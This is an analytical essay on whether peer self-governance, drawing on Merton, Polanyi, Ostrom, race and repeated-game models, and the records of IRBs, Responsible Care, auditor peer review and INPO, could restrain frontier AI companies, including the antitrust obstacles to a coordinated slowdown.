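# Collegial self-governance as a model for frontier AI research

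## What collegial self-governance is, and how frontier AI research is organised

Collegial self-governance means that a body of experts governs itself through shared norms and peer judgement. Outsiders may pay for the work and depend on it, but the members decide who is competent to do it and whether it has been done well. In universities, for example, academics referee one another's papers, vote on one another's appointments, review experiments for harm to participants, and share expectations about what to publish and when. It is less clear whether the same arrangements could steer the people who build the most capable AI systems, because most of those people work for companies, and the arrangements developed in universities, hospitals and learned societies.

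### Professions, markets and bureaucracies

The American sociologist Eliot Freidson gave the idea its best-known theoretical form. His *Professionalism* (2001) compares three ways to organise work. Consumers control work in a free market, managers control it in a bureaucracy, and specialised workers control their own work in a profession. These are ideal types, and real institutions mix them. Doctors in a group practice, for example, may settle medical questions among themselves, split the profits as a business would, and have someone who assigns tasks.

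Freidson's *Theory and the Professions* (1989) defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. For that control to last, the work must require discretionary judgement and abstract knowledge that members teach in universities. Members also need a near-exclusive right to perform certain tasks, usually granted through a credential, and the sole right to supervise and evaluate the work.

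An occupation cannot award itself these privileges. Freidson observes that occupations, apart from soldiers, police and some criminals, have no power of their own. They have knowledge and skill, and must persuade those who do hold power, above all the state, to protect their position. So they form associations, write codes of ethics and promise to discipline members who abuse the public's trust, though he adds that their performance rarely if ever matches these claims. The strong collegial control that doctors and lawyers enjoy is therefore partly a grant from government, and a community whose only sanction is its own disapproval starts from a weaker position.

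### How scientists keep order: Merton and Polanyi

No statute reserves physics for physicists, yet scientists do hold one another to standards. The sociologist Robert K. Merton looked for the explanation in a shared ethos. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, sets out four norms:

- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it.
- "Communism", in the sense of common ownership: a finding belongs to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps the credit and little else. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm.
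- Disinterestedness: scientists are accountable to their peers, so that honest work pays whatever their private motives.
- Organised scepticism: scientists suspend judgement and test beliefs against evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions hold sacred.

In Merton's account, scientists follow the norms "on pain of sanctions" and because they have absorbed them into their own conscience. He did not suppose that scientists are better people than others. He found no written code, and inferred the norms partly from the indignation scientists show when a colleague breaks one. Later sociologists disputed how far scientists follow these norms, and some proposed a set of counter-norms.

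Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, was more interested in how coordination works without a coordinator. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) describes a group of helpers assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches what the others place and looks for the next piece that fits. A central director would slow them to the pace of one person. Scientists coordinate in the same way by responding to one another's published results. They also share the work of quality control. Each scientist understands only a small part of science but can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlaps form a network that applies much the same standards from astronomy to medicine. Authority in this network is "established between scientists, not above them", and through it scientists decide who gets university posts, which papers journals print and where grants go.

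Polanyi meant this as a defence against attempts to steer science. He thought science could not be guided towards public welfare, since nobody can foresee what a discovery will lead to. When he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme in January 1945 about technical uses for the theory of relativity, neither could think of one, and the atomic bomb followed within months. He allowed that people can halt a branch of research but not that they can shape it. Márta Fehér cites Paul Feyerabend's complaint that Polanyi leaves outsiders no way to judge science, and the sociologist Charles Thorpe argues that Polanyi never reconciled his picture of science as a community bound by tradition with his picture of it as a market in ideas. Feyerabend's complaint matters especially for AI, because most of the people a dangerous system could harm are outsiders. Polanyi also set aside research in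 industrial and government laboratories, so his argument does not cover the places where most frontier AI work happens.

### Four mechanisms and their sanctions

In peer review, an editor or funder sends a manuscript or proposal to other researchers in the field, who advise for or against it. Polanyi lists three criteria for their judgement: plausibility, scientific value (accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the interest of the subject) and originality. Danger is not among them, so a recipe for something harmful could meet all three. The sanction is rejection, which for a proposal means no funding. Peers can also ignore published work. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire transferred surprisingly high energies to it. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiment, but none believed the result or thought the experiment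 worth repeating.

Publication norms govern what researchers disclose, when, and in how much detail. Merton's example of a breach is the chemist Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself and was both admired and disapproved of. Journals have since made some of these norms conditions of publication. In *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science*, Jamieson and McNutt list three that major journals adopted: authors must register their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, disclose conflicts of interest, and deposit their data and code.

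A community can use the same channels to enforce restraint. In a Stanford HAI interview (*Rob Reich*, 2022), the political philosopher Rob Reich recalls that biomedical researchers agreed to a moratorium on using the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human eggs, sperm and embryos. When one researcher edited embryos anyway, colleagues ostracised him, meetings withdrew their invitations and no journal would print his articles. The Chinese government also imprisoned him, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of reputation would have achieved alone.

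Tenure, by contrast, limits what an employer can do to a researcher. The *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940), agreed between the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges, sets out the standard US terms. After a probation of at most seven years, a university should end an appointment only for adequate cause, except in cases of retirement for age or a genuine financial emergency. A professor who disputes the charges should receive them in writing, may bring an adviser, and has a right to answer before every body that judges the case. Where possible, both a faculty committee and the governing board consider the case, and other scholars testify when the charge is incompetence. These terms are meant to protect freedom of research, teaching and outside speech, and to provide enough economic security to attract able people.

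Academics in the tenure system can be expelled, and their colleagues share in the decision. Colleagues commonly vote on whether a junior academic stays after probation. In its guidance on dismissals, the AAUP asks faculty to be willing to recommend a colleague's removal when necessary, and governing boards to give full weight to a faculty judgement in the colleague's favour. What tenure has protected in practice depends a good deal on who pays for the research.

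Ethics boards review research or products for harm. Some can only advise, but the institutional review board (IRB), which approves research on human subjects at US institutions, can block a study. It got that power in stages. In 1947, after the Nuremberg trials, judges drew up ten principles for medical experiments, including voluntary consent, and professional bodies wrote codes that reflected them. By the mid-1960s, according to the National Academies' *Regulatory History*, many biomedical research organisations had voluntarily set up ethics review. Abuses still surfaced, including a 1963 study in which researchers injected live cancer cells into poor elderly patients at a New York hospital without their consent.

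In 1966 the US Public Health Service made a review committee a condition of its grants. A survey published in 1973 found that the committees at 34 per cent of 300 institutions had never modified or rejected a project. Binding regulations followed in May 1974. By then the press had exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had tracked several hundred Black men with syphilis since 1932 without treating them, even after the discovery of penicillin. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national board to regulate all federally funded research on people. His bill failed to win enough support, and Congress instead endorsed the local committees in the National Research Act of 1974. A University of Michigan study for a federal commission, which reported in 1978, found the committees much more active in requiring changes than in 1969. But nearly all their changes to consent procedures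 were to the wording of forms, and the reworded forms were no easier to read.

eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), part of the US government's online code of regulations, sets out the current rules. An IRB has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, and members with a conflicting interest cannot take part in a review. The board can approve a study, require changes, reject it, or suspend it later. University officials cannot approve research that the board has not approved. A federal agency supports covered research only once the institution certifies the board's approval, so the penalty for non-compliance is loss of funding. IRBs are therefore a hybrid of local judgement and government enforcement.

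IRBs have two limits that matter for AI. They have jurisdiction only over research that is federally funded or regulated, so a company does not need IRB approval for unregulated research it funds itself. Federal rules also exclude the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from the risks a board should consider. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also try to reduce risks to living people outside the study whom the research exposes to harm. Even then, boards would consider only people close to a particular project.

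Reich describes a pilot at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in which a panel drawn from anthropology, history, medicine, philosophy and other fields reviews every project that seeks one of the institute's grants. The review works because applicants want the money. Ethics boards inside AI companies lack this leverage, since the management they review can usually overrule or dissolve them.

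### Where frontier AI research happens

Industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Fudan University's commentary on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field. Computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some frontier developers, such as Google, own their machines. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent almost all of their computing power from the big cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Either way, the machines are allocated by commercial decision rather than by scientists' peer judgement, as research grants are.

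The companies also own the code and the trained models, and choose what to reveal. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the training code, parameter counts (a measure of a model's size), dataset sizes and training times of some of their most resource-intensive models. Merton thought such private ownership of technology was incompatible with common ownership of findings, and quoted an 1897 US court ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public altogether. AI companies' customers are mostly lay people, and Merton also warned that scientists have more incentive to evade the norms when they deal mainly with lay people, who cannot check their claims.

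The researchers are employees. They are typically paid partly in equity, so their wealth rises with the company's value, and confidentiality agreements typically cover what they learn at work. Employment alone does not rule out collegial control. Freidson points out that in most professions salaried practice is far more common than working alone. Many hospital doctors are salaried too, though they also hold a licence.

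Doctors and lawyers cannot practise without a licence, and disciplinary bodies in which their peers have a large say can suspend or revoke it. Someone who loses a licence cannot practise for another employer either. According to *The Position of the Soviet Physician*, an account of medicine under state control, a profession characteristically claims that its work is too complex for outsiders to judge new entrants or members' misdeeds. Soviet doctors lost the independent body that could make such a claim. Licensing is therefore a form of collegial self-governance only where the profession has a real say in granting and removing licences.

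AI researchers need no licence. A company may hire anyone to train a frontier model, and a researcher dismissed by one company can join another. In the 2022 Stanford HAI interview, Reich asks for the name of any AI scientist who was excluded from respectable practice because of a model they built, and says that almost nobody can supply one. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, which places duties on organisations and their systems but does not license the individuals who build them. Proposals for a professional code or licence exist, but there is not yet a body to enforce one.

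### Does the researcher need what peers can withhold?

Each mechanism relies on the community controlling something its members want. Whether these mechanisms would work in frontier AI depends on whether researchers there need what the community controls.

| Mechanism | What peers can withhold | Does a company researcher need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Acceptance of papers; grants | Seldom: the employer pays, and a model can reach customers without a paper |
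| Publication norms | Publication, invitations, reputation | In part: a good name helps in the job market, but the employer may demand secrecy |
| Tenure | A protected post | No: managers hire and dismiss, and the researcher also lacks the protection |
| IRB | Approval, and the federal funding that depends on it | Only for human-subjects research that a federal agency supports or regulates |
| Licence (medicine, law) | The right to practise | AI has none |

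Reputation is the most important entry. Frontier companies compete for a small pool of people, many of whom trained in the same university departments and care what able colleagues think of them. But employers mainly pay for a reputation for capability, and a researcher can have an excellent one while ignoring every norm of caution. The community's disapproval would begin to have consequences if enough respected researchers refused to work with any colleague or company that broke such a norm.

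Collegial control can break down in three ways, even where peers hold something of value. One is that it fails to bind a member who can carry on without losing anything that matters. From 1956 to 1972, researchers at Willowbrook, a New York state school for children with intellectual disabilities, deliberately infected residents with hepatitis. Parents had to consent to the study to get a child into the only part of the school with room. An ethics committee had reviewed the study, and according to the National Academies chapter, the Tuskegee study had apparently gone through some review as well. Both continued until press reports provoked a public reaction.

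Capture happens when a body meant to oversee an interest comes to serve it. In corporate law, the pressure comes from clients. Drawing on a study of the Chicago bar, Freidson notes that lawyers in large firms, the richest and most prestigious part of the profession, have less power over their clients than neighbourhood lawyers have over theirs, even though they too have licences, a code of ethics and an association. Clients who are few, organised and wealthy "call many of the shots". Freidson is writing about lawyers' control over their own work, but an association whose leaders came from such firms would face the same pressure. A frontier AI researcher is even more exposed, with one employer instead of several clients and only a handful of comparable employers to move to.

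Outpacing means that research moves faster, or arrives in greater volume, than reviewers can handle. This can happen even when reviewers are independent and can impose real sanctions. In February 2024 Elisabeth Bik, who is known for spotting faked images in scientific papers, doubted that she could still recognise a good AI-generated image. She added, in remarks that Jamieson and McNutt quote, that there were probably many fake papers that experts could no longer identify. Journals could still reject such papers, but their referees had no reliable way to identify them.

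## When peers can restrain one another: theory and the record of other industries

Researchers who want to hold back a dangerous line of work face two problems. The first is that one of them may misjudge the danger and go ahead alone. The second is that they may all see the danger and still go ahead, because each expects a rival to do so anyway. Philosophers and economists have modelled both problems. Chemical companies, auditors and nuclear operators have tried to solve the second by policing themselves, and their records are long enough to test the theory.

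### One mistaken member is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. All of them want what is best for the public, but each has to estimate whether publication would do more good than harm. Each estimate contains some error, and the person with the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. The term "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

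Suppose that an action would in fact do harm, and that each of N researchers wrongly judges it worthwhile with probability p. One researcher refrains with probability 1 − p, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each researcher has an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful action as beneficial and taking it, the chance that at least one does so is 40 per cent among ten researchers and 92 per cent among fifty. In the paper's example, the true value of the action is −1 and each agent's estimate varies around it with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit, and with four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about half.

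The formula assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one researcher's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. Frontier AI researchers often trained in the same departments and read the same papers, so their errors probably overlap, which lowers the chance that anyone acts. If all fifty held the same opinion, the probability would fall back to 5 per cent, but nobody would object when that opinion was wrong.

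The result also depends on who counts as a member. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. If five companies each decide as a unit, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 23 per cent, and over ten such decisions it is back to 92 per cent. Leaking a dangerous method takes no computing power, so in that case N is the number of people who know the method. The model also leaves out self-interest. Someone whose shares gain from a release is more likely to judge it harmless, and if that raises p to 0.10, the chance that at least one of ten researchers wrongly goes ahead is 65 per cent.

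Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their information, unless sharing it is dangerous. They can require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four agents only on an estimate above 1. Or they can keep their own opinions but let a vote or an existing rule decide what they do. Biologists did this in 1974 when they paused recombinant DNA work until the Asilomar conference, and cryptographers did something similar in 1981 when they accepted voluntary prepublication review.

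In the model, a majority vote does almost as well as perfect knowledge. Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote among those able to act excludes people who gave up that ability because they thought the work harmful, such as a researcher who resigned from a frontier company, as well as everyone else the action would affect.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to count against the principle, since mavericks who defied their peers started much of what people now count as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this its main argument. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects more narrowly that the curse affects people who act on their first estimate, and largely doesn't affect those who allow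 for their own fallibility. In answer to the historical objection, Bostrom and colleagues say that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed, and that scientists today defer to authority much less than they did before the Enlightenment.

The objection is strongest for whistleblowers, because a norm against acting alone would also discourage an employee from reporting a reckless release. There is some reason to treat releasing a model and reporting a release differently, since a company cannot recall a model once outsiders have copied it, but a regulator can check a report before acting on it.

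### Races and hidden cheating

Companies also want to win, which the unilateralist's curse leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

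Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so teams cut safety to that level, or keep full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and the enmity e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

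More information increases the risk in this model. If every team knows every other team's capability, the two-team risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts corners to stay in front. This is weak support for secrecy among real companies, because the teams in the model choose once and can never respond to one another. Real companies interact repeatedly, so it helps to see how a rival behaves.

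The standard theory of repeated games shows why. Two companies choose in each round whether to hold back or race:

- R is what each earns per round when both hold back.
- P is what each earns per round when both race.
- T, the temptation, is what a company earns per round by racing while the other holds back. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P.
- δ, the discount factor, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a company gives to next round's earnings compared with this round's. An impatient company has a low δ.
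- k is the number of rounds for which cheating stays hidden.

Each company holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races for good. A cheat therefore earns T for k rounds and P ever after, where it could have earned R throughout. Comparing the two streams of earnings, holding back pays if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. δ must therefore be at least 0.50 if cheating is discovered after one round, 0.71 after two, 0.79 after three and 0.84 after four. Companies that would keep an agreement if cheating were discovered quickly may break it if cheating can stay hidden. Even with four hidden rounds, a δ of 0.67 would be enough if the temptation payoff T fell to 3.5, and 0.71 would be enough if T stayed at 5 but mutual racing became much worse for everyone (P = −3).

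Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, apply the same logic to frontier AI. Two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, and a company that slows down alone may just lose its lead. In one worked example, the leader faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up.

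Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. In part of the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. At low risk no agreement holds at any delay, and at high risk pacing can hold at every delay. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, and name METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They also assume that the disaster ends the companies' own profits, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Companies would have less reason to slow down if the disaster fell mainly on outsiders.

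*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that cannot restart once they stop and are unsure whether their rivals are rational or will never stop. When companies have little trust that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Detecting faster that a rival has stopped does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait until it has seen the other stop.

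Experimenters have turned the race into a laboratory game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play. Two companies choose Safe or Unsafe for at least five rounds, and from then on the race has a 0.2 probability of ending after each round. Against a safe rival, an unsafe company earns 2.4 per round to the rival's 0.6 and pulls ahead towards a prize of 100, but it may lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the equilibria for players who always make the same choice. Only racing is stable if the risk of ruin from constant unsafe play is below about 52 per cent, both racing and safety are stable between 52 and 92 per cent, and only safety is stable above 92 per cent. The exact figures depend on the large prize, but the three zones match those of Fudenberg and Koh. In the experiment, the players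 who turned to unsafe development were those who had fallen behind.

### Ostrom's conditions

Some groups do sustain restraint for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied villages and farming communities that shared pastures, forests and irrigation water without selling them off or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter, and the official who caught offenders kept half the fine. Ostrom identified eight features that long-lived arrangements tended to have:

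1. Clear boundaries around the resource and the people entitled to use it.
2. Rules that fit local conditions.
3. A way for the people under the rules to help change them.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Sanctions that start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
7. A government that lets the users organise.
8. For larger systems, several layers of organisation, with small groups inside bigger ones.

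The fourth and fifth, monitoring and sanctions, correspond to k and P in the repeated game. Monitoring shortens the time cheating stays hidden, and sanctions increase the penalty for it. Villagers who share a pasture can also count each other's cows, and those who overgraze it go hungry too. Companies can seldom observe one another so easily, and the people they harm are often elsewhere.

### Chemicals: peer pressure without a sanction

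The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes set no emissions targets, firms graded their own progress in a yearly report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

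King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with the rest of the industry, using a federal register in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of those firms were members, but they owned about a third of the factories. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each factory's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

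Dirtier firms were more likely to belong, and in the main analysis members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference lost statistical significance once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the evidence supports a finding of no visible benefit better than one of harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members did. The models explain little of the year-to-year variation, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully.

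King and Lenox attribute the pattern to opportunism: membership makes firms look alike, so a poor performer can benefit from the group's good name without doing the work. They add that the companies were protecting a shared reputation more than clean air or water, and an association can protect a reputation by changing public opinion. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found collective-action problems in the programme. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that a federal report credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. He also says that effective programmes discipline members with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

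### Auditors: peers who inspected one another

US accounting firms did have outside checks from other accounting firms. Auditors examine the books of public companies on behalf of investors, and after a run of scandals in the 1970s, a Senate subcommittee under Lee Metcalf called for the federal government to take control of auditors' standards. In 1977 the profession's own institute, the AICPA, responded with a scheme for firms that audited public companies, under which each firm had to have another firm review its quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board made up mostly of outsiders monitored the process.

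The scheme ran for about 25 years, and according to accounts from the time, no reviewer ever failed one of the largest firms. In June 2001 Arthur Andersen paid a $7 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Around the end of that year, weeks after Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte & Touche finished its review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

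The Oversight Board had little leverage because the profession paid for it. In May 2000 the AICPA's section for public-company auditors refused to fund special reviews of auditors' independence that the SEC wanted. The board voted to dissolve in January 2002. That July Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave the job of inspecting auditors to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The new board has five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and its own staff inspect the largest firms every year. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies.

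The old reviews did contain useful information about smaller firms. Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox (2005) found that firms gained clients after clean reports and lost them after critical ones. Jeffrey Casterella, Kevan Jensen and Robert Knechel (2009) found in an insurer's records that weaknesses identified in the reviews helped predict malpractice claims. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that clients reacted little to the new board's inspection reports, though the law keeps the most serious criticisms out of those reports if a firm fixes the problems within a year.

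The trouble was mostly among the five firms that audited nearly all large companies. Each expected one of the other four to examine it in turn, so a harsh reviewer could expect harsh treatment later. The repeated-game condition explains this outcome too, since it shows when rivals can keep an agreement, whether or not the agreement serves the public. Frontier AI companies are closer in number to the five big firms than to the many small ones.

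### Nuclear operators: a regulator in the background

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, has the most hopeful record. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes it as a surprising success for self-regulation. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, so each operator had a strong interest in how the others behaved. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, counts 27 INPO members and calls the arrangement "self-regulation through peer review".

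INPO sends experienced plant staff, some on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant. In his slides, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists what holds operators to account: blunt language, numerical grades, confidentiality, pressure from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates. Insurance matters because, as the engineer Jack Devanney points out, the Price-Anderson Act in effect makes nuclear operators one another's insurers, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

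The regulator, the NRC, backs up INPO's oversight. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO could also take its concerns past a company's managers to its board. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. INPO's president then complained to the board about the company's response, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

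US reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, according to the Energy Information Administration. Output measures reliability better than safety, and these figures cannot isolate INPO's effect. Every US operator belongs to INPO, so there is no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had for chemicals, and over the same years the NRC tightened its rules and utilities merged. Both INPO's inspections and the NRC's missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, down to a thin lining.

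Confidentiality may make peer reviewers more candid, but it can also keep outsiders from using their findings. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. The group concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated, and accused the regulator of shielding INPO's findings from the public. If the group is right, INPO's reviewers were more candid than the NRC, perhaps because they expected privacy.

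King and Lenox suggest that INPO did better than Responsible Care because it had fewer members, the NRC could punish defectors, and regulation had weakened competition between utilities. A utility with a captive local market gained little by cutting corners, so T was barely above R in the repeated game.

### What frontier AI companies have, and what they lack

| Condition | Responsible Care, to 1996 | Audit peer review, 1977–2002 | INPO | Frontier AI companies |
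|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130–160 of about 1,500 firms | Many firms, five dominant | All US nuclear operators | Perhaps a dozen |
| Who checks | Each firm, on itself | Another audit firm | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | No shared inspector |
| Sanction | Expulsion, never used | A bad report, never for the largest firms | Grades, insurance rates, referral to the NRC | None in common |
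| Threat from the state | Regulation after Bhopal | Strong in 1977, then weak until Enron | The NRC, always present | Real but erratic |
| Gain from cheating | Moderate | Moderate | Low | High |

The small number of frontier AI companies is an advantage for self-governance. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that every major frontier company except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management. But membership is voluntary, and the Forum has no legal authority or government oversight. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly describes the Forum as far from equivalent to INPO, the US nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body. It proposes compulsory insurance, with the insurer at the centre of the industry's self-regulation.

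The threat of regulation is plausible too, and it has often prompted such schemes. Jennifer Nash observes that US trade associations have imposed environmental codes on members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe. AI companies have reason to worry, since according to Thomas 80 per cent of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. In 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5 through export controls, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations, according to an article in Lawfare.

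In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet the top models. US stockbrokers regulate themselves through FINRA, under SEC supervision. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order then circulated inside the government but was not issued. A threat of regulation that comes and goes is weak support for self-regulation, as the auditors showed once Congress had turned to other matters.

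AI companies can see little of what their peers are doing. They keep training details private and use new models internally before anyone outside sees them, and this lag undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The speed of development also makes peer review harder. Auditors reviewed each other every three years, but an AI company may release several generations of models in that time, so a reviewer on the same schedule would mostly be assessing systems already out of use.

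Frontier AI companies also have no common sanction for cheating, and the gain from it is large. Thomas writes that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors pressed ahead, and that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. He proposes a body like FINRA that every frontier company would have to join, supervised by a government agency. It could require tests before release, fine a company, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, bar a company from the business. Staff on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules, much as INPO borrows engineers. FINRA supervises over 3,000 brokers on an industry-funded budget of $1.3 billion.

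The obvious worry is that the industry will capture such a body. Thomas would guard against this with independent directors and a supervising agency that has the last word. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, sees only a narrow role for such bodies in AI and thinks they cannot replace public oversight. Rival proposals would have the government license private verifiers who compete to certify AI companies. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes letting developers choose among these verifiers, and Deloitte's clean report on Andersen illustrates the danger.

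### Antitrust law

US antitrust law makes it hard for competitors to agree on restraint. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release new models more slowly can look like a cartel cutting output. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a profession may not restrain competition on the grounds that competition itself is bad for the public.

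Antitrust law also weakens sanctions. King and Lenox cite it as one reason the chemical association had so little power over members who ignored its codes. FINRA can discipline competing brokers because Congress wrote its role into law.

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked for government support for pacing the development of frontier AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later called for companies to pace development, and other chief executives backed him. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. The complaint quotes Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and the statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says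 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) identifies the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

The companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration treated the request as a way to keep new competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also oppose an exemption and suggest another way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes conflicting views on whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel.

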